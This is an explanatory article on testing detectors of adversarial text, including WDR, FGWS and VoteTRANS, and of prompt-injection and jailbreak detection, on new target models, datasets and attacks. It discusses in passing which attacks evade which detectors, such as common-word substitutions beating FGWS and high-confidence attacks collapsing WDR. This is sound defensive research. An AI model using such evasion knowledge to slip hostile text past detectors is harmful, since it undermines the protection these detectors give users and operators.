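# Testing adversarial-text detectors on new target models, datasets and attacks

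## What does a detector of adversarial text do, and what makes up one test of it?

Adversarial text is text that someone has altered so that a computer model misjudges it, while a human reader would still take it to mean the same thing. Spammers began the practice in the early 2000s to get past spam filters, and free toolkits now include more than a dozen published methods, according to *Identifying Adversarial Attacks on Text Classifiers* (Xie, Brophy and colleagues, 2022). The targets include classifiers that sort reviews, news items or comments into categories and, more recently, the large language models behind chatbots and software agents. A detector of adversarial text is a separate program that flags incoming text if it shows signs of tampering.

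Most detectors learn from examples produced with one model, one collection of texts and one method of altering them. A deployed detector will have to handle others, so researchers build it in one setting and test it in several more. The resulting tables are easy to misread without knowing how a test set is made and what its scores measure.

### Adversarial text

A sentiment classifier might label "The waiter was slow, but the food was wonderful" as positive, then label it negative when "wondrous" replaces "wonderful". In this invented example, the first sentence is the original text, the altered sentence is the adversarial text, the classifier is the target model, and the procedure that found the swap is the attack.

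Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, give a formal version. Write *f* for the target model, *f\** for an oracle that always knows the right label, *x* for the original and *x′* for the altered text. Then *x′* is a successful adversarial text if

*f\**(*x*) = *f*(*x*) ≠ *f*(*x′*), and *C*ᵢ(*x*, *x′*) = 1 for every constraint *i*.

So the target model must classify the original correctly and the altered text differently. Each constraint *C*ᵢ is a yes-or-no check that the two texts are close enough, for instance that a sentence-encoding program gives them a similarity above 0.5. Some definitions are looser. *That Is a Suspicious Reaction!* (Mosca, Rando-Ramirez and colleagues, 2022) requires only the change of prediction, though it adds that in practice people often fail to notice the alteration.

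Attacks often violate the constraints in this definition. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) sorts the constraints into four kinds: preserving meaning, staying grammatical, overlapping with the original characters, and not arousing suspicion. People rated how well the changes made by two well-known attacks preserved meaning, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.28 and 2.70, below the paper's proposed minimum of 4. In one case, a "surprisingly romantic ride" became a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues tightened the automatic checks until they agreed with human judgement, the attack success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. A good share of the "adversarial" texts in standard test sets therefore pass the software's checks without meeting the definition, and some of a detector's score may come from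 detecting clumsy prose.

### What a detector does, and what it looks at

Formally, a detector is a function *D* that returns 1 for an adversarial text and 0 for any other. It nearly always computes a score and flags the text if the score exceeds a threshold. It does not change the target model.

Other defences try to make the target model itself give the right answer despite the alteration. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked texts to the model's training data but can lower its accuracy on ordinary text. In *TextAttack*, a paper on a toolkit of that name, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) trained a small neural network on 3,000 movie-review sentences. It classified 77.3% of ordinary sentences correctly, but only 2.2% under one strong attack. After adversarial training against that attack, accuracy under attack rose to 29.6%, while accuracy on ordinary sentences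 fell to 61.9%. The loss was probably larger than usual because the model was small and had little training data, but it shows why one might prefer a detector separate from the target model. A detector is also useful when a corrected answer has no value. For example, Yoo and colleagues point out that a firm tallying customer opinion from reviews wants to exclude a doctored review, whichever label it would have received.

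Detectors differ in the trace they look for:

- **Word frequency.** Attacks tend to replace common words with rarer ones, a regularity that Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, established and turned into a detector called FGWS.
- **Reaction to a missing word.** If an attack has flipped the prediction by changing one or two words, removing one of them often flips it back, and the WDR detector of Mosca and colleagues measures this.
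- **Internal representations.** The vectors that a target model computes on the way to its answer tend to lie in unusual places for adversarial texts, and they are less stable: in Tuck and Verma (2025), *Guided Perturbation Sensitivity (GPS)*, masking a word moved them about 1.9 times as far as it did for original texts.
- **Perplexity.** This is a measure of how improbable a language model finds a text, and awkward substitutions raise it.

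Yoo and colleagues compared three of these signals on long film reviews, with each detector set to wrongly flag 10% of ordinary texts. Against one common attack, perplexity detected 49% of the adversarial texts, word frequency 85%, and their own method, which uses internal representations, 97%.

Detectors also differ in what they need, and Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) sort them on this basis in *RTD-Guard*. WDR has to query the target model once for every word, so a 200-word review takes 200 queries, whereas their own method, RTD-Guard, makes two. Methods based on internal representations need access to the inside of the model, which commercial services rarely provide. The need for examples matters most for transfer. WDR learns from thousands of adversarial texts. RTD-Guard learns from none, but it still needs a threshold, which Zhu and colleagues chose on a validation set. "Building" a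 detector on certain data can therefore mean anything from full training to choosing a single number.

### Configurations

A configuration is one combination of target model, dataset and attack. In the notation of Mosca and colleagues, (DistilBERT, IMDb, PWWS) stands for film reviews from the IMDb collection, altered by the PWWS attack to mislead DistilBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT. The detector learns from examples in the training configuration and then scores texts from the test configuration, which may be the same one.

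Four datasets recur in this literature. IMDb contains long film reviews, positive or negative, while Rotten Tomatoes contains film reviews of about a sentence each. Yelp contains reviews of restaurants and other businesses, about as long as those in IMDb. AG News contains short news items on four topics: world, sports, business, and science and technology. Yoo and colleagues give median lengths of 161 for IMDb, 152 for Yelp, 44 for AG News and 16 for SST-2, another set of film-review sentences.

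Most of the recurring attacks substitute words. PWWS takes its replacements from a thesaurus-like database, and TextFooler from words with similar vector representations. IGA chooses its substitutions with a genetic algorithm. BAE and BERT-Attack use BERT's predictions, so their replacements fit the surrounding sentence better. DeepWordBug instead introduces misspellings. Spelling checkers work fairly well against misspellings but hardly at all against correctly spelled synonyms, so most of the detectors above concentrate on word substitution.

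The number of configurations grows quickly as attacks, target models and datasets are added. Xie and colleagues ran twelve attacks against three target models on each of six datasets, for a total of 216 configurations. Tuck and Verma used 18. Yoo and colleagues planned 32 but reported 30, because one attack with strict constraints succeeded on only about 80 of some 1,700 SST-2 sentences. Such gaps are common, and they tend to occur where it is hard for attacks to succeed.

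### How a test set comes into being

Suppose someone wants to test a detector on one configuration and starts with 2,000 film reviews, which should come from data the target model did not train on. The tester runs the target model on all of them and finds that it classifies, say, 1,800 correctly. Only those 1,800 are attacked, because the model already misclassifies the rest. On their datasets of abusive comments, Xie and colleagues attacked only the correctly classified comments that were toxic, reasoning that few people would want to make a harmless comment look abusive.

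Next, the attack runs on the 1,800 reviews. It might flip the prediction for 1,250 and fail on 550. Researchers usually keep only the successes, which can itself distort results. The success rate depends heavily on the configuration. In the collection of Xie and colleagues, TextFooler succeeded on 92% of attempts with tweets about climate change and 51% with IMDb reviews, while BAE succeeded on 36% with the IMDb reviews. Because this step is slow (one attack took Yoo and colleagues up to 44 hours for 5,000 IMDb reviews), researchers generate adversarial texts once, store them and draw samples later.

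The test also needs harmless texts alongside the 1,250 adversarial ones. Mosca and colleagues pair each adversarial text with its original, which gives 2,500 texts, half of them adversarial. Yoo and colleagues describe two other arrangements. In the first, the harmless texts are all 2,000 starting reviews, including those that the target model got wrong and those on which the attack failed. The target model's accuracy and the attack's success rate then determine the proportions, which in this example are 1,250 adversarial texts to 2,000 harmless ones. In the second, the tester draws the harmless texts from a separate sample and chooses the proportions freely. The arrangements pose somewhat different tasks. With pairs, the topic and most of the wording are the same on both sides, so the detector has little except the alteration to tell them apart.

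If the classes are unequal in size, the tester balances them. Mozes and colleagues randomly sampled as many unaltered texts as there were adversarial ones, did this 10,000 times, and averaged the scores. Xie and colleagues repeated examples from the smaller classes. Balancing makes scores easier to compare, but it produces a test in which half the texts are attacks, unlike any ordinary stream of reviews.

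The next step is the data split, which divides the data into a training part and a test part. When the data consists of pairs, it is sensible to keep both texts of a pair in the same part. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detectors of injected instructions, groups every paraphrase and disguised variant of a source text before the split, so that they all go into the same part. In the running example, 1,000 pairs might go to training and 250 to the test. Published sizes are of a similar order. Mosca and colleagues trained on 3,000 texts from one configuration and tested on 500 from each of the others, or slightly fewer where an attack had not produced enough. Tuck and Verma generated 5,000 texts for training and 1,000 for testing in every configuration.

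To test transfer, one leaves the trained detector unchanged and repeats all the earlier steps, up to the scoring, for a new configuration.

### The scores

Say the detector gives these (invented) results on the 250 test pairs:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial texts | 230 | 20 | 250 |
| Original texts | 25 | 225 | 250 |

Adversarial recall, or the true-positive rate, is the share of adversarial texts that the detector flags. In the table, it flags 230 of 250, or 92%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that it flags, which is 25 of 250, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged texts that are adversarial, which is 230 of 255, or 90.2%. Unlike recall and the false-positive rate, precision depends on how common adversarial texts are in the data.

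The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall. For the adversarial class, F1 is 2 × 0.902 × 0.92 / (0.902 + 0.92), or 91.1%. For the original class, precision is 225/245 and recall is 225/250, so F1 is 90.9%. The macro-averaged F1 is the unweighted mean of the two scores, 91.0%.

Detectors with the same F1 can make very different errors. A second detector that caught only 207 of the 250 adversarial texts but raised just 2 false alarms would also have a macro-averaged F1 of about 91%, even though it would miss more than twice as many attacks as the first. On a balanced test set, macro-averaged F1 is usually close to plain accuracy, so a reader who has F1 and adversarial recall can estimate a false-positive rate that a table omits. The rate is roughly 1 + recall − 2 × F1, which for the first detector gives 1 + 0.92 − 1.82, or 10%.

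F1 values from Mosca and colleagues and from Yoo and colleagues are also not directly comparable. Mosca and colleagues report the average F1 over both classes, while the figures in Yoo and colleagues match the F1 for the adversarial class alone. For perplexity on IMDb, Yoo and colleagues give a true-positive rate of 48.7% at a false-positive rate of 10%, with an F1 of 61.4%. On balanced data, the macro-averaged F1 would have been about 68%. (They define the true-positive rate in words as precision, but their numbers only work if it means recall.)

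All these measures require a threshold, but the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not. AUROC is the chance that a random adversarial text gets a higher detector score than a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If three adversarial texts score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and three harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.1, the adversarial text scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, and AUROC is 0.89. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (Akinrele and Gowda, 2026) distinguishes this ranking view from the deployment view, in which the detector must allow or block each text while keeping false alarms within a limit. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) explains that a detector can rank well overall and still miss most attacks of one type at a strict threshold, because AUROC averages over all possible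 false-positive rates, including high ones that no operator would accept.

### Jailbreaks and injected instructions

For large language models, the detector's task is formally the same. Akinrele and Gowda define it as classifying prompts as benign (0) or adversarial (1). But the attacks are different. A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model produce content it would otherwise refuse to produce. An injection is an instruction planted in material the model processes, such as an email or a web page, in the hope that the model will obey it. Because these attacks have no class label to flip, "error" now means a forbidden answer or an action the user did not request.

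Jailbreaks are also hard to pair with harmless originals. Many are written from scratch and have no earlier version. Others do have one, such as a forbidden request to which an attacker has added a string of odd characters, but the request is still forbidden without the string and cannot serve as the harmless example. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore took their harmless prompts from unrelated sources: Dolly, a curated set of instructions, and ToxicChat and WildChat, which contain messages from real users. Their attacks came from twelve families of jailbreak. The adversarial and harmless texts in such a test differ in topic, style and origin as well as in the presence of an attack, and a detector can use any of these differences to tell them apart.

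A software agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, and a detector can screen what each tool returns for injected attacks. AgentDojo is a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks for such agents. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran its recorded tool calls once in a clean environment and again with an attack planted wherever the benchmark allows one. Liu labelled an output as injected if it differed between the runs and as benign if it stayed the same. With three types of attack, this gave 432 injected and 585 benign outputs, and every injected output has a clean counterpart.

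Those runs used no language model, so nobody knows whether a given injection would have misled one. The definition for classifiers centres on the target model making an error. Here that condition is dropped, and "adversarial" means only that someone tried to mislead a model. Tehabsim and colleagues make the same reservation about their recall figures, which count attack prompts detected, not harmful answers prevented. The target model can even be left out of the configuration altogether, because many injection detectors read only the text. For these detectors, changing the target model makes no difference unless the attacker adapts the text to it.

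The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is measured per tool output or per task. An agent may call several tools for one task, and Liu counts the task as blocked if the detector flags any of their outputs. PIGuard, a detector released in 2025, flagged 29.5% of AgentDojo's harmless outputs at its default threshold, including a message that only confirmed a password change. These flags blocked 59.8% of the tasks.

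## What happens when only the target model, the dataset or the attack is changed?

Suppose a detector scores 90% in its training configuration and 70% when the target model, the dataset and the attack are all new. Any one of these changes, or a combination, could have caused the drop. The usual way to find out is to change one component, keep the other two fixed, and score the detector again without retraining it.

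The target model, dataset and attack are not fully independent, however. For a detector trained on (DistilBERT, IMDb, PWWS), replacing DistilBERT with an LSTM, an older kind of neural network that processes a text word by word, also changes the adversarial texts, because PWWS chooses its substitutions by querying the model it attacks. Replacing IMDb with AG News also changes the target model. A classifier with two outputs for positive and negative reviews cannot sort news into four topics, so "DistilBERT" now refers to a separately trained copy with four outputs. A new attack leaves the target model unchanged but succeeds on a different selection of reviews. A single change therefore means changing one label in the configuration and everything that depends on it.

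In May 2022, Mosca and colleagues published a set of such tests that others have since reused. They compared their own detector, WDR, with the older FGWS and encouraged other researchers to test defences on mismatched models, datasets and attacks. All their target models and attacks date from 2020 or earlier, so the exact scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the test design remains more useful.

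### How WDR works

WDR, or "word-level differential reaction", measures how the target model reacts when a word is removed. Word-substitution attacks usually try to change as few words as possible, so each replacement must have a large effect on the prediction. In an untouched text, a single word rarely has that much effect.

A classifier computes a raw score, or logit, for each class and predicts the class with the highest one. Let ŷ be the class it predicts for the full text *x*. To get the WDR of the word *xᵢ*, one puts an "unknown word" marker in its place, runs the target model again on this shortened text *x*∖*xᵢ*, and computes

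WDR(*xᵢ*) = logit(*x*∖*xᵢ*, ŷ) − max over *y* ≠ ŷ of logit(*x*∖*xᵢ*, *y*).

The result is the margin by which the predicted class still leads its nearest rival. A negative value means that the prediction has flipped.

Mosca and colleagues illustrate this with a review that calls a film "absolutely the worst trash I have ever seen" and "a sick joke". The attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", and the classifier then classified the review as positive.

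| Word removed from the original | WDR | Word removed from the adversarial text | WDR |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 6.89 | none | 4.02 |
| worst | 3.43 | tough | −3.64 |
| sick | 6.76 | silly | −2.75 |
| absolutely | 6.86 | absolutely | 0.79 |

The classifier predicts positive for the adversarial text. With "tough" removed, the logit is −1.50 for positive and 2.14 for negative, so the WDR of "tough" is −1.50 − 2.14 = −3.64 and the prediction returns to negative. In the original text, removing even the most important word, "worst", does not change the prediction, which still has a margin of 3.43.

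The attack did not change the word "absolutely", and removing it from the original review makes almost no difference. Removing it from the adversarial text, however, cuts the margin from 4.02 to 0.79. The target model is less certain about the altered review as a whole, and a detector that receives all the margins can use this lower certainty as well as the two negative values.

Once every word has a WDR, the program sorts the scores by magnitude and pads the list with zeros to a fixed length. The list contains only scores, and sorting removes the word order. The number of classes does not matter either, because each score compares the predicted class only with the highest-scoring other class. A detector built on two-class film reviews can therefore run on four-class news without modification.

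A classifier then learns to tell the lists of original texts from the lists of adversarial ones. Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost, which builds a series of small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. Their model had 29 trees with a maximum depth of three. They had also tried five other kinds of classifier, and the choice mattered little, at least in the training configuration. When all six were trained and tested on IMDb reviews that PWWS had altered to mislead DistilBERT, F1 ranged from 90.4% for a simple neural network to 92.4% for XGBoost.

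They also used SHAP, which estimates how much each input contributes to a prediction, to check what XGBoost had learned. The first three positions in the sorted list had the most influence, and negative values made a prediction of "adversarial" more likely. This fits the idea behind the method, since two or three replacements are enough to change the target model's prediction for most texts.

### How FGWS works

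FGWS relies on attacks replacing words with rarer ones. Mozes and colleagues measured this difference in rarity on IMDb reviews that PWWS had altered to mislead RoBERTa. The replaced words had an average natural-log frequency of 6.9 in the training data, while their substitutes averaged 4.4, so a substitute was typically about twelve times rarer than the word it replaced.

FGWS is designed to reverse the substitution. For each word with a frequency below a threshold δ, it finds similar words in a thesaurus and among the word's neighbours in a vector space. It then replaces the word with the most frequent of these if that one is more common. The target model classifies both versions of the text. If its confidence in the class it first predicted drops by more than a second threshold, γ, FGWS flags the text.

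For example, PWWS turned "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" into "a impertinent odoriferous and playful romantic comedy". RoBERTa had classified the original as positive with 99.9% confidence, but it classified the altered version as negative with 56.3% confidence. FGWS restored "smart" and "sweet", which returned the prediction to 99.9% positive. Confidence in "negative" therefore fell from 56.3% to about 0.1%, enough for FGWS to flag the text.

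Mozes and colleagues set δ at a percentile of the word frequencies and chose γ so that FGWS flagged no more than 10% of unaltered validation texts. Mosca and colleagues tuned δ in both of their training configurations and got 0.9 each time, presumably the 90th percentile. FGWS therefore has the same F1 on a given test whichever configuration they tuned it in.

### The tests of 2022

Mosca and colleagues used two training configurations, (DistilBERT, IMDb, PWWS) and (DistilBERT, AG News, PWWS). The first had 3,000 training texts and the second had 2,400. Every test with a single change used 500 texts except IGA on AG News, which used 446.

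The table gives F1, with adversarial recall in brackets, both in percent. The WDR figures are averages over 30 data splits. In each row, everything not named in the first column is the same as in the training configuration.

| What changed | WDR trained on IMDb | FGWS, same tests | WDR trained on AG News | FGWS, same tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.1 (94.2) | 89.5 (82.7) | 93.6 (94.8) | 89.5 (84.6) |
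| Target model: LSTM | 84.1 (86.8) | 80.0 (69.6) | 94.0 (94.2) | 88.9 (84.9) |
| Target model: CNN | 84.3 (90.0) | 86.3 (79.6) | 91.1 (91.2) | 90.6 (87.6) |
| Target model: BERT | 92.4 (92.5) | 89.8 (82.7) | 92.5 (93.0) | 88.7 (83.2) |
| Dataset: AG News or IMDb, whichever is new | 93.1 (96.1) | 89.5 (84.6) | 91.4 (93.0) | 89.5 (82.7) |
| Dataset: Rotten Tomatoes | 74.1 (85.1) | 78.9 (67.8) | 75.8 (78.5) | 78.9 (67.8) |
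| Attack: TextFooler | 94.2 (97.3) | 86.0 (77.6) | 95.7 (97.3) | 87.0 (79.4) |
| Attack: IGA | 88.5 (95.5) | 83.8 (74.8) | 86.7 (93.6) | 68.6 (58.3) |
| Attack: BAE | 88.0 (96.3) | 65.6 (50.2) | 86.4 (94.5) | 55.8 (44.0) |

The F1 scores of the two detectors are probably not directly comparable. The WDR scores are consistent with an average over both classes, but the FGWS scores, like those in the original FGWS paper, are consistent with the F1 of the adversarial class alone. The clearest evidence is a test with short reviews and BAE, where FGWS has a recall of 18.5% and an F1 of 29.4%. If that F1 were an average over both classes, FGWS would have to flag nearly 60% of the original texts, whereas an F1 for the adversarial class alone implies about 7%, which is far more plausible for this detector.

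Converting the FGWS scores to averages would add about one point where FGWS does well and about five to eight points on the two BAE tests. WDR would keep a clear lead on BAE, but some of its narrower leads would shrink or disappear. The recall figures do not have this problem.

### A new target model

The WDR detector trained on IMDb lost about eight points when the target model was an LSTM or a CNN, a network that scans a text in short stretches of neighbouring words. It missed somewhat more attacks on these two models, and its false-positive rate, estimated from recall and F1, roughly doubled from about 10% on DistilBERT to 19% on the LSTM and 21% on the CNN. It lost nothing on BERT, which is unsurprising because BERT and DistilBERT are closely related.

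The detector trained on AG News still worked well on the same kinds of network. It scored 94.0% on the LSTM, slightly above its score on DistilBERT, and 91.1% on the CNN. Switching from DistilBERT to an LSTM therefore does not by itself make the detector fail, and something about these networks on film reviews must contribute.

The scale of the logits is one possible cause. WDR uses raw margins, which can differ in size between networks. A decision tree trained on DistilBERT to flag margins of 2 would raise many false alarms on a network whose ordinary margins are around 2. Mosca and colleagues do not test this. FGWS also fell by more than nine points on the LSTM with IMDb, although it was not trained on DistilBERT's margins, so these texts may simply be hard to classify.

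In these tests the detector always queries the model under attack. Xie and colleagues separated the model that the attack aims at from the model that the detector examines. Their collection, the Text Classification Attack Benchmark or TCAB, contains about 1.5 million successful adversarial texts aimed at BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another language model of the same generation. Their detector combines several kinds of information:

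- surface properties of the text, such as its length, capital letters and unusual characters, along with BERT's representation of the text;
- how probable language models find the words;
- the reaction of a classifier to the text, including its internal activations and gradients (a gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes).

The reactions always came from a RoBERTa classifier. When the attack had also targeted RoBERTa, detection accuracy was 84–97%, depending on the dataset and on whether the detector used logistic regression or decision trees. When the attack had targeted BERT or XLNet, accuracy was 83–91%.

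Xie and colleagues held nothing out in this comparison, so these two ranges are not a transfer result. The detector was trained and tested on attacks against the same target model. The difference between the ranges shows how much accuracy the detector lost when it examined the reactions of a model other than the target, and the loss varied by dataset. With decision trees, accuracy fell from 97.2% to about 91% on IMDb but stayed between 84% and 85% on Civil Comments, a set of reader comments from news sites.

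A separate experiment did hold out the target model, training the detector on attacks against two of the models and testing it on attacks against the third. Accuracy was between 80% and 92%, averaging 85% for logistic regression and 87% for decision trees. The decision trees had one large drop, on IMDb attacks against RoBERTa, from 97.2% when they trained on attacks against RoBERTa to 82.3% when they trained only on attacks against the other two models. On SST-2, the corresponding drop was from 89.5% to 88.7%. As with WDR, the effect of a new target model depended heavily on the dataset.

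### A new dataset

Moving WDR between IMDb and AG News had little effect. The detector trained on film reviews scored 93.1% on news, and the one trained on news scored 91.4% on film reviews. The subject matter, number of classes and typical text length all changed at once, so this is fairly strong evidence that WDR had learned something other than the vocabulary of film reviews, which it could hardly have learned because it never receives any words.

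Both WDR detectors fell to around 75% on Rotten Tomatoes, although it consists of film reviews with two classes, like IMDb. Mosca and colleagues attribute the drop to the shortness of the texts. The estimated false-positive rate, the share of ordinary sentences wrongly flagged as adversarial, was about 37% for the detector trained on IMDb and 27% for the one trained on AG News.

FGWS has the higher F1 on Rotten Tomatoes, 78.9%, and putting both detectors' scores on the same scale would widen its lead. But it missed almost a third of the attacks, while the WDR detector trained on IMDb missed about 15%. The better choice for a user depends on how harmful a missed attack is compared with a false alarm.

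Xie and colleagues did not hold out a dataset. They needed attacked examples from a dataset to identify the attacks used on it, and they describe finding features that generalise better across domains as an open problem.

### A new attack

A change of attack separates the two detectors most clearly. WDR caught between 93.6% and 97.3% of the adversarial texts from TextFooler, IGA and BAE, although it had trained on PWWS alone. FGWS did reasonably well against TextFooler, but against BAE its recall was about 50% on IMDb and 44% on AG News. (For IMDb, the paper gives 50.2% in one place and 55.2% in another for the same test, so one of the two is presumably a misprint.)

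BAE takes its replacement words from BERT's predictions, and they are often common words. Xie and colleagues print examples in which BAE changes "rotten pulp" to "fresh pulp" and "never manages" to "still manages". FGWS replaces only rare words, and "fresh" and "still" are not rare. If FGWS leaves the swapped word in place, the target model's confidence hardly changes and FGWS does not flag the text.

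WDR measures how the target model reacts when a word is removed, so the frequency of the replacement is irrelevant. If swapping "never" for "still" flipped the prediction, removing "still" is likely to flip it back. An attack that changes only a few words needs those words to have a large influence on the prediction, or it fails. It doesn't need them to be rare. Rare words are a by-product of how some attacks find synonyms, and an attack with a better source of synonyms can avoid them. A detector based on the target model's reaction can therefore keep working when the attack changes, even if the new attack defeats a detector based on word frequency.

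Mozes and colleagues anticipated this problem and left open whether FGWS would work against attacks with a smaller difference in frequency between the original words and their replacements. They tried limiting existing attacks to words as common as the originals, but this left far fewer candidates and made the attacks much weaker, so the experiment did little to answer the question. BAE is a better test because it draws its candidates from a different source.

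WDR's F1 did fall, to 86.7–88.5% against IGA and 86.4–88.0% against BAE. Recall stayed high, so the cause must be false alarms, which rose from an estimated 8–10% in the training configurations to around 20%. The harmless texts in these tests are unaltered and come from the same dataset, but they include only originals whose classification the attack was able to change. An attack that succeeds less often probably succeeds on texts that the target model already classified with low confidence, and such texts have small margins even before they are altered.

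The result also depends on which attack is used for training and which for testing. In *VoteTRANS*, Nguyen-Son, Hidano and colleagues (2023) trained WDR on other attacks and tested it on PWWS. The target model was a CNN classifier for AG News. F1 was 95.4% after training on TextFooler, 94.1% after IGA and 88.7% after BAE. The detector trained on BAE missed 18% of the PWWS texts, whereas Mosca's detector trained on PWWS missed only about 5% of the BAE texts on AG News. The comparison is rough because the target models differ, but transfer between two attacks evidently need not work equally well in both directions.

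Xie and colleagues tested new attacks under easier conditions, because their detector had already trained on a range of other attacks. They held out three attacks on RoBERTa: Pruthi, which introduces typing errors; FasterGenetic, which swaps words; and VIPER, which swaps characters for similar-looking ones. Average accuracy was 82% for logistic regression and 86% for decision trees, but individual results ranged from 66% to 98%. On IMDb, the decision trees detected VIPER with 87.4% accuracy and logistic regression with 66.4%. On Civil Comments, logistic regression did better, with 75.2% compared with 66.1% for the decision trees.

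Differences of this size between two classifiers with the same features also cast some doubt on how Mosca and colleagues chose XGBoost. They compared their six classifiers only in the training configuration, where all the scores were within two points. Classifiers that perform similarly there may perform quite differently on an attack they were not trained on.

WDR's high recall also depends on the target model having low confidence in its wrong prediction. All four attacks in these tests try to succeed with few changes, and most stop as soon as the prediction flips, which keeps that confidence low. If an attacker continues until the model's confidence is high, removing a single word may no longer restore the original prediction. Nguyen-Son and colleagues found that WDR's F1 fell to 25.0% on adversarial AG News texts that the target model had misclassified with at least 90% confidence. Mosca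 and colleagues expected that detectors like theirs might lead to attacks that do not depend on a few influential words.

WDR did well in a milder test, in which Nguyen-Son and colleagues used PWWS to try to fool the CNN and the detector at the same time. With WDR in place, PWWS's success rate dropped from 88.8% to 5.2% on AG News and from 100% to 16.4% on IMDb. But PWWS still relies on a few influential substitutions, which are what WDR detects, so an attack designed to spread its effect over many words would be a harder test.

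### VoteTRANS, a detector without training

Nguyen-Son and colleagues reasoned that a detector cannot overfit to a training configuration if it learns nothing from one. They designed VoteTRANS on this basis and tested it on the configurations that Mosca and colleagues had used.

VoteTRANS borrows the substitution method of an existing attack, which the paper calls the auxiliary attack. For each word in a text, it generates a set of replacements and has the target model classify every resulting version. It flags the text if, for any word, the majority vote among these predictions differs from the model's label for the input text, or if the vote is tied. In the paper's example, an attack changed "test wireless" to "tryout radiocommunication" in a news item about a project "to test wireless public transport", which changed a CNN's label from science and technology to business. When VoteTRANS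 replaced "radiocommunication" with "radio", "wireless" and similar words, the majority label was science and technology, so it flagged the item as adversarial.

The main version uses the attack that produced the adversarial texts as its auxiliary attack, and a second classifier, usually RoBERTa, also votes. This version scored an F1 of 96.9% on (DistilBERT, IMDb, PWWS), compared with 92.1% for WDR. It scored 94.8% on the LSTM and 95.4% on the CNN, the two target models on which WDR had lost eight points. On IMDb with BAE it scored 97.7%. Its score also fell on Rotten Tomatoes, to 83.8%. On AG News with BAE it scored 85.8%, slightly below the 86.4% of the WDR detector trained on AG News.

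A defender will not normally know which attack produced a text, so the more realistic version always uses PWWS as the auxiliary attack. Changing only the attack then reduced detection performance slightly. On IMDb, F1 was 97.7% for TextFooler, 95.9% for IGA and 96.3% for BAE. On AG News, the scores were 95.7%, 93.2% and 85.3%, respectively.

VoteTRANS requires no adversarial examples, but someone still has to choose an auxiliary attack and, usually, a supporting classifier trained for the same task. Both choices affect the result. Nguyen-Son and colleagues tried a range of auxiliary attacks for detecting PWWS texts aimed at the CNN on AG News, where WDR scores 91.1%. Without a supporting classifier, F1 was 94.6% with TextBugger, 90.1% with IGA and 41.4% with Checklist, a method that swaps neutral details such as names and numbers. With RoBERTa as the supporting classifier, Checklist rose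 to 83.9% and the others all scored at least 92.8%. The auxiliary attack therefore plays part of the role that the training attack plays for WDR, although most choices worked.

VoteTRANS is also slow on long texts. With RoBERTa as a supporting model, it averaged 8.9 seconds per text on a balanced IMDb test set, compared with about one second for WDR or FGWS. Unaltered reviews took 17.5 seconds because VoteTRANS can stop early only if it finds something suspicious. Checking only the most important 5% of words reduced the average to about half a second, and F1 was still 94.7%.

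### Later detectors

Tuck and Verma report that two newer detectors, *TextShield* (2023) and Sharp, have outperformed both FGWS and WDR. Like WDR, TextShield measures the importance of each word, but it uses gradients, which show how strongly each word affects the prediction without removing the words one at a time. A learned detector uses these importance scores to classify the text, and a second component tries to correct the texts it flags. TextShield needs access to the target model's internals, whereas WDR needs only the logits. Sharp measures how steeply the target model's error rises around a given text.

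Tuck and Verma also criticise detectors that analyse a model's outputs, including WDR, because they "often overfit to particular attacks". The 2022 results do not support this for word substitutions, since WDR's recall stayed above 93% on every new attack when the dataset and target model were unchanged. The criticism is better supported for confident misclassifications, where F1 fell to 25.0%.

Word importance is still central to detectors published in 2025. According to Tuck and Verma, TextDefense measures the spread of importance scores within a text. Alhazmi, Aljubairy and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretability of Deep Learning Models Detect Textual Adversarial Distribution?*, look for signs of an attack in the scores that interpretability methods assign to words. Like VoteTRANS, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence with Integrated Gradients for the Detection of Adversarial Attacks*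 combines word importance with voting. It uses gradients to find the most influential words, replaces them with synonyms and takes a vote on the label.

Tuck and Verma continue the practice of testing the three components separately, reporting results for new datasets, new attacks and new target models. Their baselines are TextShield and Sharp. They had to rebuild TextShield from its description because the official code was unavailable. They left out WDR and FGWS, so their scores cannot be compared directly with those from 2022.

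## Does a lower score mean that the detector failed to transfer or that the test set is harder?

The WDR detector trained on long film reviews had an F1 of 92.1% on reviews of the same kind but 74.1% on the one-sentence reviews of Rotten Tomatoes. What it learned from long reviews may not apply to single sentences, in which case training it on single sentences would solve the problem. But attacks on single sentences may be hard for WDR to recognise whatever its training data, in which case that training would help little.

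The two scores come from different texts, so comparing them doesn't show whether the detector failed to transfer or the test set is harder. Training a second WDR detector on Rotten Tomatoes and testing it on the same sentences as the first could show which explanation is right. A score of 90% would mean that the original detector failed to transfer, while 76% would mean that the sentences are difficult.

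### Source drop and transfer loss

Write *s*(A, B) for the score of a detector trained on configuration A and tested on configuration B. Its home score is then *s*(A, A), and there are two ways to measure how badly it does on B:

source drop = *s*(A, A) − *s*(A, B)

transfer loss = *s*(B, B) − *s*(A, B)

The term "source drop" comes from Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, who call the transfer loss "target drop". The two are related by

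source drop = transfer loss + [*s*(A, A) − *s*(B, B)].

The term in brackets is the difference between two home scores. It doesn't measure transfer, because each detector is tested on the configuration it was trained on. If B is a harder configuration than A, the term is positive and inflates the source drop. The transfer loss compares two detectors on the same test set, so any difficulty that affects both equally cancels out.

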